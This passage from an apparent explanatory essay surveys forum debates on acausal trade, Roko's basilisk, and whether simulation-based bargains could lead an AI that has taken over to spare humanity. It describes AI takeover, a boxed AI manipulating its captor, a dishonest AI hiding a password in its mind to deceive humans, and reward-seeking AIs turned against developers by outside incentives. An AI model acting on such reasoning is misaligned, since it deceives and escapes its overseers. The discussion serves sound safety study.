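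Yudkowsky replied in the comments that only agents who behave like idiots when faced with a commitment would get into such races. If someone demanded $6 of a $10 pot and threatened to leave them both with nothing otherwise, Yudkowsky would agree with a probability slightly below five sixths. The bully would then average just under $5, and so would gain nothing by demanding more than half. A commenter who appears to be Dai had been working on the problem on and off since 2009 and didn't know how to turn this response into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky agreed that he had described what a solution should look like but didn't have one.

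Another commenter wondered why an agent couldn't commit to doing whatever the best game theory turns out to recommend, with an exception for anything it had failed to consider. The commenter expected an extremely capable mind to think very carefully before simulating anyone, but saw that this plan could fail. For example, if Ben simulates only Ada's first 100 steps of thought, he won't find out that she saw her mistake on the 101st.

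The 2023 post on confusions makes a more basic objection, which is that a strategy can be the best one in advance and still end in conflict. In the table above, driving on is Ada's better choice if she is more than 90% sure that Ben will swerve. If each is 95% sure that the other will swerve, both drive on and crash, though neither has miscalculated. More thought may not prevent this, because whoever learns that the other is committed to driving on has to swerve, so each has a reason to avoid learning the other's plan. Being updateless doesn't help either, because two agents who both ignore whatever would weaken their bargaining position are again playing Chicken without knowing each other's plans. A policy of demanding only a fair share, and resisting anyone who demands more, avoids conflict only if nearly everyone adopts it.

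The post's author still expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, since fair demands are less risky than aggressive ones, and objects only to treating this as guaranteed. In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* went further, arguing that agents can resist acausal influence by not simulating each other until they have committed. Within days, its author found a potentially fatal flaw. He then defended the proposal only as a way to stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating into disaster.

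### Threats from the future

If agents can make promises across time and space, perhaps they can make threats too. In July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future AI devoted to humanity's good might punish people who had known about threats to human survival and hadn't given all their spare income to reducing them. People who foresaw the punishment would then give more. The idea became known as Roko's basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because only those who had thought of the AI would be in danger. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* points out that Roko meant it as a reason not to build such an AI. Other users promptly rejected the argument.

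Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post and banned the subject for several years, which led many outsiders to think he believed its argument. LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk* page quotes his later explanation that he had thought Roko's scenario obviously wrong but worried about possible variants. Once the AI exists, punishing people for the past uses up resources and gains it nothing. Some decision theories would allow an agent to carry out the threat anyway, but a blackmailer would much rather be believed without having to do so. To be sure the AI wasn't bluffing, a victim would need very detailed knowledge of it, and in 2014 Yudkowsky thought nobody on Earth had enough. He also thought a sensible agent would accept acausal trades that benefit both sides and ignore all blackmail, though he had no formal proof that this was possible.

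Someone who understands a distant AI too poorly to be blackmailed by it also can't be sure that it will keep its side of a bargain. In his 2010 comment, Yudkowsky said he would leave any worthwhile acausal trades to a friendly superintelligence, which is consistent with this argument.

### Norms instead of deals

Critch, whose proof-based programs cooperate without simulating each other, thinks it is a mistake to focus on single partners. In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), he argues that a civilisation should ask what distant civilisations in general would value or tolerate, since many of them could then reward it at once. He expects the answers to include norms about respecting boundaries. For example, just as people should get my consent before entering my home, aliens should get our consent before visiting Earth. He argues that such norms are easy to find because anyone who thinks about the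 subject can guess that others will think of them too. He believes moral philosophers have been doing something like this all along.

This would make *e* much larger, because any civilisation that works out the norms counts as a partner. But civilisations might not all work out the same norms. One reviewer of the post pointed out that human moral philosophy reflects human biases and circumstances on Earth. Perhaps, for example, most civilisations have a norm against logarithmic spirals, for reasons we know nothing about, and we are breaking it.

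Another commenter asked why civilisations would settle on norms when they could merge their utility functions and pursue the result. Critch replied that merging also requires norms, because the parties have to decide whether to add or multiply their utilities and what to do about anyone who exaggerates their preferences to get a larger share. A commenter who favours ECL concluded instead that there is one best compromise morality for everyone, in which a person's own values count as one sample among countless others. Under both proposals, Ada doesn't have to find Ben, but she still needs a reason to think that if she follows the norm or the compromise, others are more likely to follow it too.

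### Taking without giving

In the 2026 discussion of Davidson's *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*, a commenter raised a problem that gets worse as the number of civilisations grows. There are too many to simulate them all, so each civilisation can only simulate a sample and use the statistics to decide how to trade. A civilisation could then benefit from others that never simulated it in particular, and give nothing back. If enough civilisations did this, trade might collapse.

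Davidson answered that more civilisations also means more simulators. If each simulates a million others, each is simulated a million times on average. A civilisation could choose to reward only the simulated civilisations that it sees rewarding those in their own simulations. Davidson thought this arrangement would be stable, though he wasn't sure we could reach it.

Davidson's reply deals with the sampling problem if the simulated civilisations are chosen at random, because almost none would then escape notice. But a simulation that shows whom Ben rewards must also contain Ben's simulations of others, and perhaps the simulations those others run, which brings back the regress that Critch's proofs were meant to avoid. A world in which nobody rewards anyone would also be stable, since a civilisation that started rewarding others on its own would get nothing in return.

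Free-riding is less of a threat to ECL. Oesterheld's calculation depends on how many agents are correlated with Ada, not on how many others take without giving. If she gives in to the temptation to free-ride, that is evidence that agents like her will do the same.

### Agents in separate rooms

Stuart Armstrong began a 2017 series of posts on acausal trade by admitting that he had never really understood it. His model has a number of rooms, each with some probability of containing an agent. The agents never meet, can act only in their own rooms, and may not know what the others want or how many rooms there are. Each can produce something that another agent values, at a loss by its own standards.

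Armstrong describes a "double decrease" in trading networks. When fewer agents contribute to a network, those who remain get less out of it, so they also contribute less. If half the members leave and the rest halve their contributions, the total falls to a quarter. Growth compounds in the same way when more agents contribute.

Armstrong lists several things that could shrink a network. The agents may be so unusual that nobody can guess they exist. Their goals may offer no useful exchange, or their decision procedures and ideas of fairness may be incompatible. Their makers may also have designed them not to trade. Armstrong had expected to find subtle theoretical questions, but concluded that most of the problems were practical. He thought a lot of trade might still take place if the number of potential agents were absurdly high, which it would probably need to be to make up for the guesswork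 of dealing with partners who "exist only in our heads".

That conclusion depends partly on what Armstrong left out. He assumed a finite number of rooms, because nobody knows how to rank infinitely many disconnected pieces of a universe. He set aside how to compare different agents' utilities and how they would bargain, and defined a fair deal as one that benefits both sides equally. He also excluded deals from behind a veil of ignorance, in which an agent must give some weight to goals it might have had. He wrote that if those deals were allowed, acausal trade might amount to every agent maximising one joint utility function, including on behalf of agents that never came to exist. It would then be hard to explain why an existing agent that gains nothing by joining should accept.

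## Would acausal trade lead an unaligned AI to spare humanity?

Suppose humans build an unaligned AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and it takes over the world. It could turn Earth into paperclips along with everything else. Some writers on the two forums hope it would leave people alive anyway, in return for a reward from somebody in another world.

The earliest version of this idea that David Matolcsi found while writing *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* was posted by Rolf Nelson on the SL4 message board in 2007. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* later covered it briefly under the name "anthropic capture". The AI suspects that it is in a simulation and behaves well in case whoever runs the simulation is watching.

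### What would the AI get out of it?

In 2022, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on FDT, argued against a claim he kept hearing, that an AI following LDT would leave humanity a few stars. He thought the claim assumed that agents with a sophisticated decision theory are friendly to one another. Soares said that such an agent cooperates only when this gets it more of what it wants. It would defect against a rock labelled "cooperate", because nothing it does can change the rock's move, and he argued that the same applies to people who build an unaligned AI by accident.

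Soares considers a bargain made before the AI is released. He imagines an AI in a locked box that promises its captor half the universe in exchange for release, though he thinks a real one would manipulate the captor instead. A captor who can't follow the AI's reasoning might give it a 50% chance of keeping its word, and decide that a quarter of the universe on average is better than anything the next AI is likely to offer. But if a treacherous AI looked the same, this captor would release it just as readily. In the terms used for Ada and Ben, *p* − *q* is zero, because the chance of release is the same whether or not the AI would keep its word. An AI that breaks its promise therefore ends up with twice as many paperclips as one that keeps it.

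An honest AI has good reason to make its mind easy to read, but a dishonest one has even more reason to fake this. Soares suggests that a dishonest AI could hide a password in a part of its mind that people don't understand, then deal fairly with alien superintelligences clever enough to find it and cheat everyone else. He thinks anyone able to rule out such tricks would understand minds well enough to build an aligned AI, and so wouldn't need the bargain.

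Simulations don't obviously help, because people who have only what the AI leaves them can't give back more than it gave up. Suppose people promise that if the AI leaves them half the universe, they will use it to run many copies of the AI and reward the copies that share, so that the original can't tell whether it is a copy. If the AI takes everything, it gets 1 universe's worth of paperclips and nobody runs the copies. If it gives up half and gets back 1% of the universe as a reward, it has 0.51.

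### Ten planets for one

Matolcsi agrees with that calculation, but his own proposal relies on civilisations with more resources. Some civilisations like ours may solve alignment without any bargain and then settle a large part of the universe. He wants them to use a little of it as follows.

1. They simulate many societies on the verge of building advanced AI, in enough detail to fool an AI that has only just become able to take over. If computer simulations aren't convincing enough, they can use real planets surrounded by fake stars.
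2. When an unaligned AI takes over one of these societies, they watch what it does. The behaviour they want is for it to prevent other dangerous AIs, leave people alone, and rewrite its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years.
3. It has to do this before it becomes clever enough to work out whether it is in a simulation.
4. If it does, they reveal themselves and give it 10 real planets. If it doesn't, they stop it, and the most it can expect is a server to run on.

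An unaligned AI that takes over the real Earth can't rule out that it is in one of these simulations. Let *s* be the probability it assigns to being in one. If it is in one, it gains 10 planets by sparing people, and if it isn't, it loses 1. Sparing them is worthwhile when 10*s* is more than 1 − *s*, so *s* must be more than 1 in 11. The AI can therefore have a reason to spare people even if it thinks it is probably in the real world.

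The timing matters because the AI will eventually find out whether it is in a simulation. Once it has spread across many galaxies, it may decide that nobody would bother to simulate all of that, but by then it will have already rewritten itself.

The captor's problem disappears too, since the simulators watch the AI, with superintelligent help, and don't have to guess whether it will keep its word. As with other simulation-based trades, even an AI that follows CDT has a reason to take part.

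Soares had also argued that people couldn't specify what they wanted in terms an alien mind would understand, but Matolcsi asks for something simple. He would reduce the AI's reward of 10 planets in proportion to how many people it killed, but would still give it 2 planets if it permanently left some of humanity alive and free. The AI has to predict what the simulators would reward, much as it learned in training to predict what people would reward. He doesn't think the offer is a threat, since he would try to leave even an uncooperative AI glad that it had existed.

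Soares saw no more reason to expect simulators to reward an AI for kindness to humans than for filling the universe with corkscrews. Matolcsi replied that an AI wondering who would simulate Earth at this particular moment would naturally think of Earth's own descendants. That seems right as a first guess, though he admits that the AI might think of so many other possible simulators that Earth's descendants no longer stand out.

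### How often do humans win?

The AI's estimate of *s* depends on how often civilisations like ours succeed. Let *w* be the fraction of Everett branches in which they do, and suppose each successful civilisation runs *N* simulations while an unaligned AI takes over in every other branch. For every 1 − *w* real takeovers there are *wN* simulated ones, so the AI does better by sparing people when 10*wN* is more than 1 − *w*. If *w* is 1%, each successful civilisation has to run at least ten simulations, which makes 10*wN* equal to 1, just above the 0.99 needed.

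Ten simulations require 100 planets in prizes, however, and one simulation with a prize of 100 planets would work equally well, because only the total prize matters. A commenter compared this to two people who might fight over a pie. If Alice would win with probability 1 − *p*, Bob can expect to settle for a share of roughly *p*, and simulating Alice a million times doesn't increase that share.

Matolcsi accepted this for an AI that maximises its expected number of planets. He would still run many simulations, because the first AI to take over might reason more like a person and take the offer seriously only if it thought it was probably in a simulation. Another commenter guessed that a slice equal to a hundred-millionth of the AI's expected resources would be enough to keep it from killing people.

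Soares thinks *w* could be far smaller than that. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of surviving shouldn't conclude that it survives in 20% of branches, because the outcome may already be nearly certain and only look open because of our ignorance. If survival needed 75 quantum coin flips to land well, it would happen in about 1 branch in 4 × 10²², and Soares calculates that the survivors could hardly buy a single star with everything they owned. But Earth has only about a 330,000th of the Sun's mass, so if the AI charged by mass and the survivors had nobody else to save, they might just be able to buy a planet.

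Matolcsi also doesn't see why the branches have to split off now. A civilisation that diverged from ours 200 years ago would be enough, if it was similar enough to come up with the same plan. Another commenter argued that if Soares lowers the risk of takeover by even 1 in 10 billion, that alone would make survival vastly more common than 75 coin flips suggest. Quantum chance affects which children are born, so a little luck a few decades ago could have produced another person as useful as he is. Matolcsi added that if the odds really were as bad as 75 coin flips, Soares would do more good by working on malaria.

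Soares answered that 75 was the number of flips at which survivors could no longer trade for a star, not his estimate of the odds. He agreed that 75 well-chosen flips 50 years ago would very likely have been enough to save humanity. But survivors whose history split from ours that long ago would have many more lost worlds to care about, and less reason to pick ours. He compared the arrangement to an insurance pool with high premiums, whose members tend to need a payout at the same time.

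### Which AI should they pay?

Unaligned AIs won't all have the same goal. Soares pointed out that some might want giant gold obelisks rather than paperclips, and that the survivors would struggle to work out which kind of AI had killed everyone elsewhere. Matolcsi answered that they don't need to know. If they simulate the creation of many AIs and reward each with some of whatever it wants, every goal should turn up among the rewarded AIs about as often as among the real ones.

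Soares doubted that the survivors could get the proportions right. He thought they would mostly simulate civilisations that could never have arisen, and so spend their planets on AIs that don't exist. Similarly, it is easy to describe a plausible arrangement of gas molecules in a box, but extremely hard to find one that could really have come from gas released in one corner long ago. Matolcsi thought the AI couldn't tell a real history from a merely plausible one either, so the odd details of its own world would be no evidence that the world is real.

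After a long exchange, Matolcsi offered to bet $100 that judges would side with him. Soares conceded the point while they were settling the terms. He accepted that convincing simulations could be enough even if the simulators' guesses were poor, and that the simulators could also wait for a real species nearby to launch an unaligned AI and use that as their sample.

Soares still thought the simulations were an unnecessary complication. Friendly aliens could openly offer to buy the AI's human captives, or stored copies of their minds, and the AI might keep some in case a buyer came along. He expected such a future to be weird rather than nice, since many of the buyers would follow their own whims.

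An AI that had already won could also run simulations of its own past. A commenter suggested that it could use them to convince its younger self that it had nothing to fear from human simulators, and that it would have far more resources than humanity to run them. But an AI that wants planets in the outside world has nothing to gain or lose in a simulation that doesn't offer any, so these copies don't affect the choice between gaining 10 planets and losing 1. To change that choice, the AI would have to reward its copies with planets for killing people. Matolcsi doubts that it would offer more than humans, some of whom would give many planets to save one Earth.

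### The price of a year's delay

By sparing humanity, the AI may give up more than one planet. If the quickest way to start colonising space is to turn Earth's whole surface into factories, sparing people delays the AI, and the expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach in the meantime. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that each year of delay loses three galaxies, or about one part in 5 billion of what is reachable. Rival aliens might take more galaxies during the delay. Matolcsi puts the total loss at no more than one part in 100 million for each year of delay.

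If humans succeed in 10% of branches, compensating the AIs in the other branches for one year of delay would take about one part in 11 million of the survivors' resources. Matolcsi believes enough people would contribute to raise that much. If humans succeed in only one branch in a billion, the same year would take ten times everything the survivors had, and Matolcsi admits that the trade gets difficult there. Delay is therefore a stronger objection than the loss of the planet, at least for an AI that cares about every last galaxy. An AI that didn't care that much, or that wanted time to think before sending out probes, could leave Earth alone and build its factories on Mars.

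### Would the winners pay?

Matolcsi promised to put a lot of his own resources into the plan if he lives to see a good future. He worries that once he and his friends are safe, he might decide that 10 planets for 1 is a poor bargain, and he wants his present self to have a say.

A commenter replied that nothing we can do today would bind those future people. He compared it to a child who vows to spend all his money on comic books when he grows up, a vow the adult would ignore. Matolcsi thought an adult who had become rich might well honour a vow to spend a hundred-millionth of his fortune on action figures. The commenter wasn't convinced, since people who see good uses for every galaxy would miss even that fraction.

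The AI also doesn't need to be certain that the winners will hand over the planets. If it thinks there is only an even chance that they will, the prize is worth 5 planets to it instead of 10, and *s* has to be more than 1 in 6. The plan would fail if nearly all the winners thought the planets had better uses. Soares suspects the planets do have better uses, because he thinks one big universe full of people may be more than twice as good as two small ones. Matolcsi replied that a small faction who disagreed could provide all the planets. He added that anyone who warns parents that AI will kill their children, but would refuse to spend a billionth of the future on preventing that, ought to mention the refusal.

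Even if all of this works, it protects people only after the AI is secure. Matolcsi expects an AI still competing for power to use weapons of mass destruction if they improve its chances, because losing a few planets is trivial compared with losing the universe.

### Kindness without a bargain

If sparing humanity takes so few resources, an AI might do it without any incentive. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI with no feelings about humanity at all would destroy all life on Earth. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks Soares is too confident that an AI would care so little. He argues that humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed, would collectively spend far more than a millionth of their resources on the wishes of weaker creatures. An AI that spent even a trillionth on ours could let us live. He adds that AIs learn from human writing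 and are rewarded for seeming kind to people.

Soares replied that there are countless ways to care about a creature's wishes, and most of them wouldn't keep us alive and well. He suspected that if we met a young alien species, we would be more likely to teach them about friendship than to give them what they asked for. Christiano thought most people would notice if the aliens hated the plan, and would then stop. During the exchange, Soares moved slightly towards thinking that an unaligned AI might keep people around and change them to suit itself.

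Christiano deliberately left acausal trade out of this argument, though he considers it very relevant to whether people would survive. He still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, partly because even an AI that cares about us slightly may kill people in a war or in its hurry to industrialise.

### Do AIs respond to distant rewards?

Nobody has shown that a real AI would change its behaviour for a reward from distant simulators. The closest evidence comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, in which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) taught versions of an OpenAI model that the grader scoring its work favoured one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in training followed the grader's preference more often. Training can therefore make a model act on its beliefs about whoever gives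 the rewards, but this experiment involved an ordinary grader whose existence was not in doubt.

In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), Alex Mallen considers AIs that mainly want reward, or want developers to keep using them. Mallen warns that such AIs may be so easy to satisfy that outsiders could turn them against their developers, perhaps even with "remote incentives" offered from outside the AI project. Matolcsi would welcome an AI like this. If it cared only about its own survival, he would guarantee that survival in exchange for it handing the world to an aligned successor. But an AI that is so easily won over would presumably consider other offers too, including from those who don't want people to survive.

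### What happens to the rest of the universe?

Matolcsi's bargain saves one planet and leaves the AI with everything else. He accepts that this is a bad deal for someone who wants as much happiness as possible, since it gives a paperclip maker 10 planets that could have been full of happy people in exchange for 1. How much is lost in a takeover then depends on whether anything the AI does with its galaxies is valuable.

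In 2018, Christiano guessed that letting an unaligned AI flourish on its own terms would recover about 25% of the value lost by failing at alignment, but said that more thought could move his estimate to zero or above 90%. He saw no reason to assume that the AI would resemble our children; it might be more like a corporation that spreads through space maximising some odd goal derived from profit.

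Christiano did think that some unaligned minds would make good successors, and his example is a kind of acausal trade. A civilisation simulates the evolution of another intelligent species and, shortly before that species reaches the same stage of technology, gives it control of the real world. If every civilisation did this, they would in effect swap planets, which Christiano thinks would be far better than each of them running a 10% risk of extinction. To keep selfish civilisations from taking a planet without giving one up, each would test whether its simulated species was willing to do the same for somebody else. Any civilisation considering the plan might be inside such a test, so even a selfish one has a reason to hand over its planet.

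A commenter objected that judging the simulated species means predicting how it would judge a third one, and so on. Christiano thought one could fake the results of the species' own experiments and watch what it did next. The commenter suspected that predicting an alien society this well would be about as hard as aligning an AI. Christiano called the plan implausible and kept it as a fallback. He much preferred building an aligned AI, because people could then take their time deciding whether to hand the universe to anyone else.
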